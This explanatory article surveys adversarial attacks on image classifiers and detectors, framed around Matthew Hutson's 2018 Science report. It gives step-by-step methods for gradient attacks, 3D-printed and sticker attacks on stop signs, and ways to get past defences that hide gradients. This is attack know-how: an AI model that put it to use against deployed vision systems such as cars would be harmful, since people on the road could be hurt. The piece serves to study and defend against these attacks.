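# Matthew Hutson's reporting on adversarial examples and fragile neural networks

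## Who Matthew Hutson is and what he reported in 2018

Matthew Hutson is a freelance science and technology writer who lives in New York City. In July 2018, on the occasion of the International Conference on Machine Learning in Stockholm, he reported for *Science* on adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to an AI system, such as a photograph or a road sign, so that the system misreads it although a person would not. His examples included a 3D-printed turtle that an image recognition program labelled a rifle. Researchers had described the weakness by 2014, and they still have no fix for it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that people's eyesight remains far harder to fool than neural networks, despite some ten years of research.

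Hutson came to AI through psychology. He has a degree in cognitive neuroscience from Brown University and one in science writing from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he wrote his thesis on AI and creativity, according to Fundación Bankinter's page on him. He worked as news editor of *Psychology Today* and published a popular book on irrational beliefs, *The 7 Laws of Magical Thinking*, in 2012. ExpertFile's page on him also lists a job writing about physics at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory. He is a contributing writer at *The New Yorker* and writes for *Science*, *Nature*, *Scientific American* and *The Wall Street Journal*, according to his profile on the site of WISE, a Qatari education organisation. His author page at *Scientific American* lists articles on subjects including tip-of-the-tongue feelings, hopping gelatinous robots and a beatable Go program.

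### How an attacker follows a gradient

The programs in Hutson's story are classifiers, models that assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. Nearly all image classifiers are now neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights learned from data. The network receives a photograph as a list of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, 150,528 values in all, which programmers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The network combines these values with its weights to produce a score for every label, then outputs the label with the highest score. An ordinary classifier always outputs a label, even if the picture looks like static to a person.

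During training, a developer measures how wrong the network's answers are and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker can use the same procedure to change the picture while keeping the weights fixed.

To do this, the attacker needs the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the model's output changes as its input changes slightly. For the score of the label "rifle", the gradient is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each value in the picture. A positive number means that raising that value a little would raise the rifle score, a negative number means that lowering it would, and the size of the number gives the strength of the effect. The attacker can compute the whole list efficiently with backpropagation, the algorithm that developers already use in training.

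The attacker starts with a photograph of a turtle, computes the gradient of the rifle score, and changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises that score. The gradient is slightly different at the new picture, so the attacker computes it again and takes another small step. If any value ends up further from the original than the attacker allows, the attacker moves it back to the limit. The loop ends when "rifle" has the top score. The total change is called the perturbation, and the altered picture is an adversarial example, meaning an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, though a person would not. This attack is targeted because the attacker wanted "rifle" specifically. An attacker who would accept any error can lower the score of the correct label instead.

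Salvatore and colleagues give the usual formal definition. For an input x with correct label c\*, an attack succeeds if it finds a perturbation δ, of size at most ε, such that the model's top label for x + δ is not c\*. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, researchers most often let each pixel value change by at most 8/255. This limit stands in for human judgement, because no formula captures what a person would fail to notice. Researchers assume, usually with good reason, that a small enough change will go unnoticed.

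In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's weights and gradients, which a black-box attacker lacks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define these terms a little differently in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the vocabulary that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes for the field. Their white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, while their black-box attacker may know nothing and be able only to send queries and read the answers. They call attacks with partial knowledge "gray-box". They acknowledge that the white-box case makes very strong assumptions, but defend it as a test against the worst possible adversary.

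The distinction gives a secret model only limited protection. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that networks with different designs, trained on different data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. An attacker can therefore build a substitute model, use its gradients to create an adversarial example, and try that example on the real target.

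### Why small changes add up

It is still puzzling that changes too small to see should move a score so far. Goodfellow and colleagues answered with a piece of arithmetic about the simplest kind of model, a linear one, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Write the weights as w, the picture as x and the perturbation as η. Then

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

and the attack changes the score by exactly w·η. Suppose no value may move by more than ε. The attacker does best by moving every value the full distance, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative, which *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) writes as η = ε sign(w). Every term of the sum is then positive. If there are n values and the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

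Suppose a picture has 150,000 values, the model's weights average 0.01 in size, and each value changes by 0.01. Each change is about two and a half of the 255 steps in which an ordinary digital image records brightness, and it adds an average of only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score. Together, the 150,000 changes add 15. If the model turns its score into a probability with the logistic function, the standard S-shaped curve for a choice between two labels, a score of −7.5 corresponds to a 0.06% probability that the picture shows a rifle. Adding 15 raises the score to 7.5 and the probability to 99.94%.

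The attack depends on the direction of each push. If the attacker moved each value by the same 0.01 but chose up or down by coin toss, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.04 (taking all the weights to be equal in size). Ordinary camera noise is similarly harmless, which is why a classifier can cope well with grainy photographs and still fail against an attacker. The effect also depends on the number of values. In a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072, the same aligned push would move the score by only 0.3. That comparison is limited, because it assumes the weights keep the same average size as the picture grows. If they shrank in proportion to the number of values, the total would not grow at all.

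Goodfellow and colleagues first tested the idea on a linear model, a logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% after they shifted each pixel value by 0.25 in whichever direction increased the model's error. The shift is plainly visible, but the images are almost pure black and white, and people still read the digits easily.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. If so, a single step along the sign of the gradient should fool a deep network as well, and it did. On handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. They also changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier of the time, by shifting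 each value in the image by 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can store.

In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* called this linear explanation "currently generally accepted", but it no longer is. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) find no consensus on the basic mechanism. They propose that networks pack more features into their internal activity than it has independent directions, so a change meant for one feature also affects others. In toy networks, changing the amount of packing changed robustness, and changing robustness changed the packing. In a full-sized image network they tested only the second effect, and making the network more robust again changed the packing.

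Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. For each label, they estimate the number of dimensions in the set of all images that a network assigns to that label with high confidence. For a standard photograph classifier, they found over 130,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528, whereas the natural photographs of any one class span about 20. If this account is right, the region that the network treats as "rifle" fills so much of the space of possible images that every turtle image lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were harder to fool, as the hypothesis predicts, though this correlation doesn't establish which causes which. The worked example is still correct for linear models and a good first intuition for other models. Whether the mechanism it describes is the main reason that deep networks fail is an open question.

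### The article in other people's words

The following account of Hutson's article draws on two short pages by other writers, not on the article itself. One of the pages is more firmly connected to him than the other.

According to an MIT News listing of press coverage of the institute, Hutson reported in *Science* that MIT researchers at the conference had demonstrated an attack in which an AI system mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. He quoted Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, who called for rethinking "all of our machine learning pipeline".

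The fuller account is *How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Fooled with 3D Printing…and Stickers*, an article on the trade site 3DPrint.com. It credits *Science* as its source without naming Hutson, but it probably retells his article, since both involve the same turtle and the same magazine. Besides the turtle, it describes a 3D-printed baseball that a classifier labelled an espresso. It also reports that the team of Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, put stickers on a stop sign and got a classifier to identify it as a 45 mile-per-hour speed limit sign. Song also mentioned that placing a Hello Kitty figure in an image recognition system's view of a street stopped the system from registering the cars there.

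The retelling then covers white-box attacks, gradients and attempts at defence. One defence compresses each image before classifying it, which makes the gradient jagged and hard to follow. A team of researchers examined nine defences from a recent conference, found that seven relied on obscuring the gradient in this or a similar way, and broke all seven, each within a couple of days. The remaining hope was mathematical proof that a model cannot be confused within set limits. Song doubted that such proofs could apply to street scenes, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian.

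The experiments, the count of broken defences and Song's remarks presumably come from Hutson's article, since the 3DPrint.com writer gives no other source for them and does not mention interviewing anyone. The 3DPrint.com writer adds their own commentary, calling the ease of fooling AI frightening, asking the reader to imagine autonomous cars faced with every graffitied sign, and hoping that developers will have fixed the problem by the time such cars are common. In the closing paragraph, the writer describes a "constant race" between hackers and those who guard against them.

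Hutson is therefore only partly responsible for framing the story as a contest between hackers and defenders. The material moves from attacks to defences to the defeat of those defences, and he probably arranged it that way. There is no evidence here that the slogan is his, and neither account shows whether he used the word "hackers".

There is better evidence that self-driving cars were the main concern. The stop sign, the vanishing cars and the undefinable pedestrian all involve traffic, and all three examples come from Song, not from the retelling. Fortune's *Researchers show how simple stickers could trick self driving cars* (2017) reported that the stop sign team had trained its own classifier for the test and wrote that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars". The 3DPrint.com piece leaves out this qualification, and Hutson may or may not have included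 it.

Each account is also predictably selective. MIT News mentions only MIT's researchers, and a 3D-printing site had good reason to lead with printed objects. Hutson may have given as much space to other work in Stockholm.

The article's documented uses are modest. MIT listed it, and 3DPrint.com rewrote it for the 3D-printing trade. The turtle became much more widely known, though not through Hutson's report alone. LabSix, the student group that made it, lists stories by BBC News and *The Guardian* among its coverage, and *Why did my classifier just mistake a turtle for a rifle?*, from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, describes wide media attention. In policy work, the stop sign has been the lasting example. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for the US standards institute in 2025, still list stop signs misread as speed limits among the field's well-known cases.

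## The turtle and the stop sign

The turtle and the stop sign posed the same problem for their makers. A gradient attack yields one exact list of pixel values, but a camera pointed at a real object never records the same list twice, because the distance, angle and light keep changing. Even small changes of this kind can defeat an ordinary adversarial example. In OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), researchers altered a photograph of a cat until InceptionV3, a widely used image classifier, labelled it a desktop computer. When they enlarged the picture by a factor of just 1.002, the top label was "tabby cat" again. Enlarging a picture blends each pixel with its neighbours, so many of the attacker's changes probably no longer line up with the weights they were matched to, and their effects cancel out.

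Some researchers took this fragility as good news for self-driving cars. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, reported that a car would misread an altered stop sign only from a small range of distances. They asked whether anyone could build an example that worked from most viewpoints, and wrote that if not, the phenomenon might be "a curiosity with little practical impact". The following week OpenAI published images that were still misclassified across many scales and angles. An improved version of that attack produced the turtle.

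### Expectation Over Transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, described the improved method, Expectation Over Transformation, at the Stockholm conference that Hutson covered. An ordinary attack looks for a picture that fools the classifier once. Theirs looks for a pattern that fools it on average over many views, by choosing x′ to maximise

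E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

For the turtle, x is the original texture, the flat colour pattern wrapped around the animal's shape, and x′ is the altered texture. A transformation, t, is one way of turning the texture into a picture, such as a view of the turtle tilted on its side in dim light. E is the average over transformations drawn at random from a range the attacker chooses beforehand. The target label is y, here "rifle", and P(y | t(x′)) is the probability the classifier assigns to that label for the picture t(x′).

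The logarithm equals 0 when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0, so a texture that works from most angles but fails badly from a few gets a poor score. The second half of the formula penalizes visible change. In it, d measures how much the altered object's colours differ from the original's in the same view, on a scale that roughly follows human perception, and λ sets the weight given to that difference.

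Nobody can compute an average over every possible view, so the attacker estimates it from a sample. At each step, Athalye and colleagues took 40 views of the object, at least 8 of them new, and changed the texture in the direction that helped most on average. This required tracing the gradient back from the picture to the texture. For a fixed pose this is simple, because each pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. The whole picture is therefore Mx + b, where x is the texture, the matrix M maps each part of the texture to its place in the picture, and b is the background. A spot on the turtle's belly contributes nothing to a view from above, so that view has no effect on how the spot is changed.

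For the printed objects, the range of transformations covered every angle of rotation, light from half to double the normal strength, camera noise, and errors in the 3D printer's colour reproduction. The camera's distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 in the simulation's units. An example that must work under a wider range of conditions generally needs a larger perturbation, and the method guarantees nothing about views outside the range.

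Athalye and colleagues first simulated 200 pairings of an object with a random target label. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of views, though the rate was much lower for some objects. They then printed a turtle with the target "rifle" and a baseball with the target "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it and moving it up and down.

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
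|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labeled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

The turtle result is strong, although slightly weaker than a caption in the paper, which describes the turtle as perturbed to pass for a rifle "at every viewpoint". The baseball fooled the classifier as intended only slightly more than half the time. Athalye and colleagues designed both objects as white-box attacks, using the gradients of a single classifier, InceptionV3, and they report no test of the printed objects on any other. The experiment therefore refuted the idea that a change of viewpoint protects a classifier, but it did not establish that another classifier would mistake the same turtle for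 a rifle. The method proved useful well beyond printed objects, including against defences that alter images at random.

### Stickers on a stop sign

A car approaching a sign sees it from a much wider range of distances than the turtle's makers had simulated. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, took on that harder case, with the further restriction that an attacker can alter the sign but not the street behind it. Their method minimises

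λ‖M·δ‖ + N + E[J(f(xᵢ + Aᵢ(M·δ)), y)]

Here δ is the perturbation and M is a mask, a grid of ones where a sticker may go and zeros everywhere else. The first term keeps the change small. N penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. In the last term, each xᵢ is a picture of the sign under different conditions, and Aᵢ rotates and scales the stickers to match the sign in that picture. J measures how far the output of the classifier f is from the target label y, in this case a 45 mile-per-hour speed limit.

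The main difference from Expectation Over Transformation is in the pictures xᵢ. Athalye and colleagues simulated all their views, whereas Eykholt and colleagues, who argued that simulation alone can miss subtle physical effects, photographed real signs at various distances, at various angles and in various light, then artificially changed the cropping and brightness.

The researchers placed the mask in two steps. First they let the perturbation cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing only a few pixels, and looked at where the changes were concentrated. Then they confined the stickers to those areas and recomputed the colours. The result was a set of black and white rectangles that a passer-by could take for graffiti. Anyone can see the stickers, so the attack depends on people ignoring them rather than on the change being invisible.

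In the laboratory, the classifier labelled the stickered sign a 45 mph limit from all 15 camera positions, 5 to 40 feet away, which gives the reported 100% success rate. The margin was sometimes narrow. From 5 feet away at a 45-degree angle, the classifier gave the speed limit a probability of 37% and the stop sign 31%. A different design, with stickers that spelled "LOVE" and "HATE", worked from 10 of the 15 positions. For the road test, the researchers mounted a smartphone on a car and drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 mph. They checked every tenth frame of the video, and the attack produced the 45 mph label in 84.8% of those frames.

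Eykholt and colleagues built the classifier themselves, for 17 common types of American road sign, and it labelled 91% of its test pictures correctly. They had full access to its weights, and they cropped every frame by hand so that the sign filled the picture. When they cropped at random instead, keeping most of the sign in view, the stickers produced the intended label only 70% of the time. The classifier still mislabelled the sign 90% of the time, which could be dangerous enough. On a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, the stickers produced the label of an 80 limit in 87.5% of road-test frames. The stickers worked on images filmed from a moving car, but the researchers did not attack any of the car's own equipment.

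### The street scene with Hello Kitty

Dawn Song, a co-author of the stop sign paper, also described a Hello Kitty that made cars disappear from a street scene. The source is probably *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2018). This is an inference from the paper's year, street scenes and cartoon cat, and from Song being one of its authors.

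If it is right, the attack altered a digital photograph, and nobody put a toy in the road. Xiao and colleagues attacked semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a picture as road, car, person and so on, producing a coloured map of the scene. They used gradients to make small changes throughout the photograph that pushed the labels towards a map they had chosen. One such map was a drawing of Hello Kitty, and another was a real street without any cars. The photograph still looked like an ordinary street to a person, but the network's map showed the cat or the empty road. The retelling of Hutson's article may have merged the two targets, or it may describe only the first, since a map filled by a cat has no cars in it either.

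This attack was less practical on the road than the stickers were. It required control over the digital image itself, and the altered pictures barely worked on other networks, even ones of the same design that had started training from different random weights. Xiao and colleagues also found a way to detect the tampering by running the network on two overlapping patches of a picture and comparing its labels for the shared area. The labels mostly agreed for ordinary photographs and disagreed for altered ones, which separated the two kinds almost perfectly in their tests.

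### Whether detectors can be fooled

Within months of the stop sign experiment, the sceptics of July 2017 raised a more specific objection. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that a car needs a detector rather than a classifier that requires a neatly cropped sign. A detector is a program that searches a whole scene, draws boxes around the objects in it and labels each box. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the stop sign team's own pictures and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

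Lu and colleagues offered several reasons. Cropping a sign tightly and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle, which the stickers were supposed to withstand. A detector's boxes are inaccurate, so the stickers appear in a slightly different place within the box each time. The stop sign team's classifiers also worked on pictures only 32 pixels wide, so an attacker had fewer pixels to change. They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

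Three of the four objectors then did so themselves. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, printed altered stop signs, stuck them over a real one and filmed them while driving past. Two of their three designs seldom hid the sign. The third, which had the most extreme pattern, worked better. Faster R-CNN detected it in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for a smaller, unaltered sign nearby. Small stickers mostly failed. Lu and colleagues suspected that tiny perturbations work by adding up numerically, which any change of view disrupts, whereas large ones work as patterns that the network recognises. They concluded that the search for boxes gives a detector some natural protection.

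The stop sign team got further with stickers in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), which attacked YOLO v2. This detector divides a picture into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each. To hide a sign, an attacker must keep the probability of "stop sign" below the detection threshold in all 1,805 boxes. The team therefore minimised the highest of these probabilities, and simulated more changes in the sign's size, position and perspective than before. YOLO v2 missed the stickered sign in 85% of video frames in the laboratory and 63.5% outdoors. A full poster, made with YOLO's gradients and shown to Faster R-CNN, hid the sign in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors.

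This showed that stickers can fool a standard detector, which settled the narrow dispute in the attackers' favour. But the objection had forced them to change their aim, from making a stop sign register as a speed limit sign in the first experiment to hiding it from the detector in this one. Eykholt and colleagues tested only up to about 30 feet and left moving vehicles to later work.

### Tests on cars that people can buy

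Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, reviewed a decade of this research and still called adversarial examples "a huge risk" for automated driving. But few researchers had tried them on a commercial car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, counted six earlier studies that had used stickers or posters to hide traffic signs or make false ones appear. Only two had tested a commercial car, and each used just one vehicle model.

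Wang and colleagues tested four cars, all from the 2023 or 2024 model years and from popular brands in the United States, and presented the results at a security conference in San Diego in February 2025. They rebuilt three published methods for hiding signs, including the stop sign team's. The cars' software was secret, so they computed each set of stickers with two publicly available detectors instead, which made these black-box attacks. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits (one could do both), so there were five functions to attack and 30 combinations of method, detector and function. For each combination, the researchers drove past the sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park.

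The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked on every run in the other two. Both successes were against the stop sign function of the same car, and one used the stop sign team's method. The original papers had reported that such transferred attacks worked about half the time on average on laboratory models. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023, but that is generous because the figure counts all the vehicles sold by five brands, and the team drove one model from each of four.

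A kind of memory may be part of the explanation. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, covered it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign. Once their software had detected it, the software stored the sign and its position until the car had passed it.

Such storage makes hiding a sign much harder. Suppose a car has five separate chances to detect a sign on its approach, and the stickers defeat each one with a probability of 50%. The attacker must succeed all five times to keep the sign hidden, and the probability of that is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An attacker who wants the car to register a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. When Wang and colleagues applied a similar calculation to the stop sign team's stickers, with full access to the detector, the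 average success rate fell from 56.8% per frame to 6.6% for the whole approach. The stickers were least effective between 5 and 10 metres from the sign, where they worked in only 10% of frames. The calculation assumes that the chances are independent. In practice, the same stickers in the same light probably tend to succeed or fail together, so hiding a sign may be somewhat easier than these figures imply.

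Memory can't fully explain the difference between the cars, though. The car that the stickers fooled had it, and the one car without it resisted every attack. The manufacturers keep their software secret, so the cause is unknown.

These tests also don't cover the attack that made the stop sign famous, because Wang and colleagues tried only to hide signs, not to make a car read one sign as another. The outcome of that attack would depend on how the car handles conflicting readings. If it keeps the first label it stores, the attacker only has to fool it while the sign is still far away. If later readings replace earlier ones, the car has to keep misreading the stop sign as a speed limit until it reaches the sign. The tests also measured what appeared on the driver's display, not whether a car braked.

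Nicholas Frosst, who worked on adversarial examples at Google before co-founding the AI company Cohere, doubts that an attacker would bother altering a stop sign. "If you want to confuse a driverless car, just take the stop sign down," he said in Nature's *AI is vulnerable to attack. Can it ever be used safely?* (2024). According to the article, fears about altered road signs "never materialized outside the laboratory". His argument is strongest against attacks that hide a sign from the car, because the car gets the same information whether the sign is missing or undetected. It also applies to attacks that make the car misread the sign, since a vandal could bolt a real speed limit sign over it. Unlike removing or covering the sign, stickers leave a stop sign that other drivers can still recognize, so the attack may go unreported. But in a car with a person at the wheel, this works against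 the attacker, because the driver can see the sign too.

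## The defences that failed and the hope of proof

Every attack described so far starts from a gradient, so one way to stop attackers is to deny them the gradient. Around 2017 several research groups built defences that did this, some on purpose and some by accident. Their networks still labelled ordinary pictures well, but an attacker's small steps no longer led to a wrong label. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this property obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which they presented at the Stockholm conference that Hutson covered. They found that such defences hide the gradient without removing the weakness.

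### Three ways to hide a gradient

Shattered gradients come from an operation that has no useful slope, such as rounding. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing the picture to the network. A value of 0.53 becomes 0.5. If the attacker raises it to 0.54, the network still receives 0.5 and the rifle score does not change. The gradient is therefore zero there, as it is everywhere except at boundaries such as 0.55, where the rounded value jumps and no gradient exists. An attacker who computes the gradient for the whole picture gets a list of zeros.

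The attacker gets past this by keeping the rounding when computing the score and ignoring it when computing the gradient. Write g for the rounding step and f for the network, so that the defended score is f(g(x)). Rounding changes a picture only a little, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat g as the identity, the operation that leaves its input alone and has a slope of 1. This gives

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z) at z = g(x)

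The attacker rounds the picture, computes the undefended network's gradient at the rounded version, and applies the resulting step to the unrounded one. After three upward steps of 0.01, the pixel value of 0.53 becomes 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 and changes the score. Because the gradients are approximate, the attack usually needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues extended the method to other operations by substituting a smooth function that behaves similarly.

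For a linear model with weights unrelated to the pixel values, rounding doesn't reduce the expected change in the score. If the attacker may move each value by 0.031 (about 8/255) and the values are spread evenly, only about 31% of them are close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it in the desired direction. But each value that crosses moves by a full 0.1, so the average change is 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.031, the same as without rounding.

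Stochastic gradients arise when a defence makes random choices, such as resizing each picture by a random amount. The gradient for one choice may be a poor guide to the next. The attacker gets around this by averaging the gradients over many choices, using Expectation Over Transformation, the same method that produced the turtle.

Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence puts the picture through a long chain of computations, for example by cleaning it up repeatedly. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the steps. With 100 steps that each have a slope of 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, and with slopes of 1.1 it is nearly 14,000. Gradients this small or large are of little use to an attacker. The attacker can instead treat the whole cleaning process as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Another option is to search only among pictures that the cleaning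 would leave unchanged, so that its gradient no longer matters.

### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations whose designers claimed they could withstand white-box attacks. They left out two that came with mathematical proofs and attacked the other nine, each within the limits its designers had set. The table gives the robust accuracy they found, which is the share of inputs a model still labels correctly under a specified attack. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, usually sorted into 1,000 categories.

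| Defence | Gradients | Pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (writes each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations (compression, rounding and others) | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (looks at an input's distance from its neighbours) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (switches off random parts of the network) | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
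| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend (cleans the picture with a generative model) | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (replaces the picture with a similar generated one) | Vanishing or exploding | Handwritten digits | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Not obfuscated | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Not obfuscated | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

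The rows are not a ranking, because the defences were tested on different pictures and under different limits on the attacker. Cascade adversarial training, for instance, scored 15% even though the attacker could change each value only half as much as in the row above.

Some defences had looked respectable in their original tests, where the best input transformations kept accuracy above 60%. The designers of random resizing had measured 32.8% accuracy under their own strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of that kind and reduced accuracy to 0%. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had scored 80%, but the new attack cut this to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves alone. Its designers had trained the combined model against a weak attack, so it had not learned to withstand a strong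 one.

*How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Fooled with 3D Printing…and Stickers*, the retelling of Hutson's article, says Athalye and colleagues broke all seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients. Their paper counts six broken completely and one, Defense-GAN, broken partly, although its conclusion also loosely refers to circumventing seven. The team found adversarial examples among the pictures that Defense-GAN's own generator could produce. A perfect version of the defence would have left these unchanged and so failed every time. The real version searches imperfectly for the closest generated picture and often finds a different one, which spoiled the attack. A second attack succeeded 45% of the time.

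The study also listed warning signs that a defence is only hiding its gradients. If a black-box attack works better than a white-box attack, the white-box attack has gone wrong, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. An attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes a single large step. Raising the limit on how much an image can be changed should let more attacks through, and an attacker with no limit should always succeed, since they could replace the turtle with a photograph of a rifle. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. The test results for thermometer encoding had shown the first sign, with examples transferred from another model reducing its accuracy to 67% while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%.

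*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that, after the list came out, Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 and found that similar methods could break every one.

### Adversarial training and its price

The defence that scored 47% works differently. In adversarial training, a developer trains a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed the idea in 2014, and Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned it into a precise goal. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise

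E[ℓ(x, y; θ)]

where ℓ, the loss, measures how wrong the model is on a picture x with correct label y, and E is the average over the training pictures. Madry and colleagues instead minimise

E[max ℓ(x + δ, y; θ)]

where the maximum is over every perturbation δ within the limit. The formula describes a contest: the attacker picks the worst δ for the current weights, and the developer picks the weights that do best against an attacker who always does so.

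Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the developer approximates it. At each training step, a program runs the gradient attack on a batch of pictures, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered versions. It has to make new adversarial examples each time because the old ones were made for weights that have since changed. With a ten-step attack, each training step needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

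Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robust accuracy that Madry's team had claimed, and they noted that the team had checked for all the warning signs. But at 47% accuracy, the model still misclassified more than half the attacked pictures, and the result does not guarantee protection against a better attack. The robustness also applies mainly to the kind of change used in training, so a model that withstands small changes to every pixel may fail when the attacker makes large changes to a few.

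Aleksander Madry told Hutson, in a remark quoted by MIT News, that researchers must rethink the whole machine learning pipeline. His method does part of this by changing the goal of training, which most of the broken defences left alone while adding something to the network or in front of it. He may have meant more than that, since the whole pipeline would also include the data and the design of the network, which his formula does not specify.

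Eight years later, adversarial training still leads the standard rankings, and its results are much better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares ordinary models with the 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with a fixed set of four attacks. The best robust accuracy is 75.28% on CIFAR-10, with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, and 62.12% on ImageNet, where the limit is half as large.

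| Pictures | Robust accuracy, best robust model | Ordinary accuracy, same model | Ordinary accuracy, best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The last two columns show that the robust models are less accurate when nobody is attacking. On CIFAR-10 the robust model mislabels 6.4% of unaltered pictures, almost thirteen times the error rate of the best ordinary model. On ImageNet the robust model's error rate is more than twice the ordinary model's. Part of this difference comes from the design of the networks. When Bunzel matched each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or similar design, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better results may now be possible.

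They may also overstate the models' robustness, because an attacker can use more than one kind of change. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) reviews a study that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst combination for each model, robust accuracy fell below random guessing. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call small perturbations a "toy" problem and judge that progress has been slow even on that.

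### What a certificate proves

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the label. Its success therefore can't be the result of testing against a weak attack, as it was for the broken defences. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017), which also appeared at the Stockholm conference, presented one of the early methods.

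Wong and Kolter begin with every picture an attacker could make from a given photograph within the limit. The network gives each picture a set of scores, and together these scores form a complicated shape that nobody can check point by point. Wong and Kolter enclose it in a larger, convex shape (one without dents), for which a computer can efficiently bound the worst case. If the original label still has the highest score in that worst case, it has the highest score for every picture the attacker could make.

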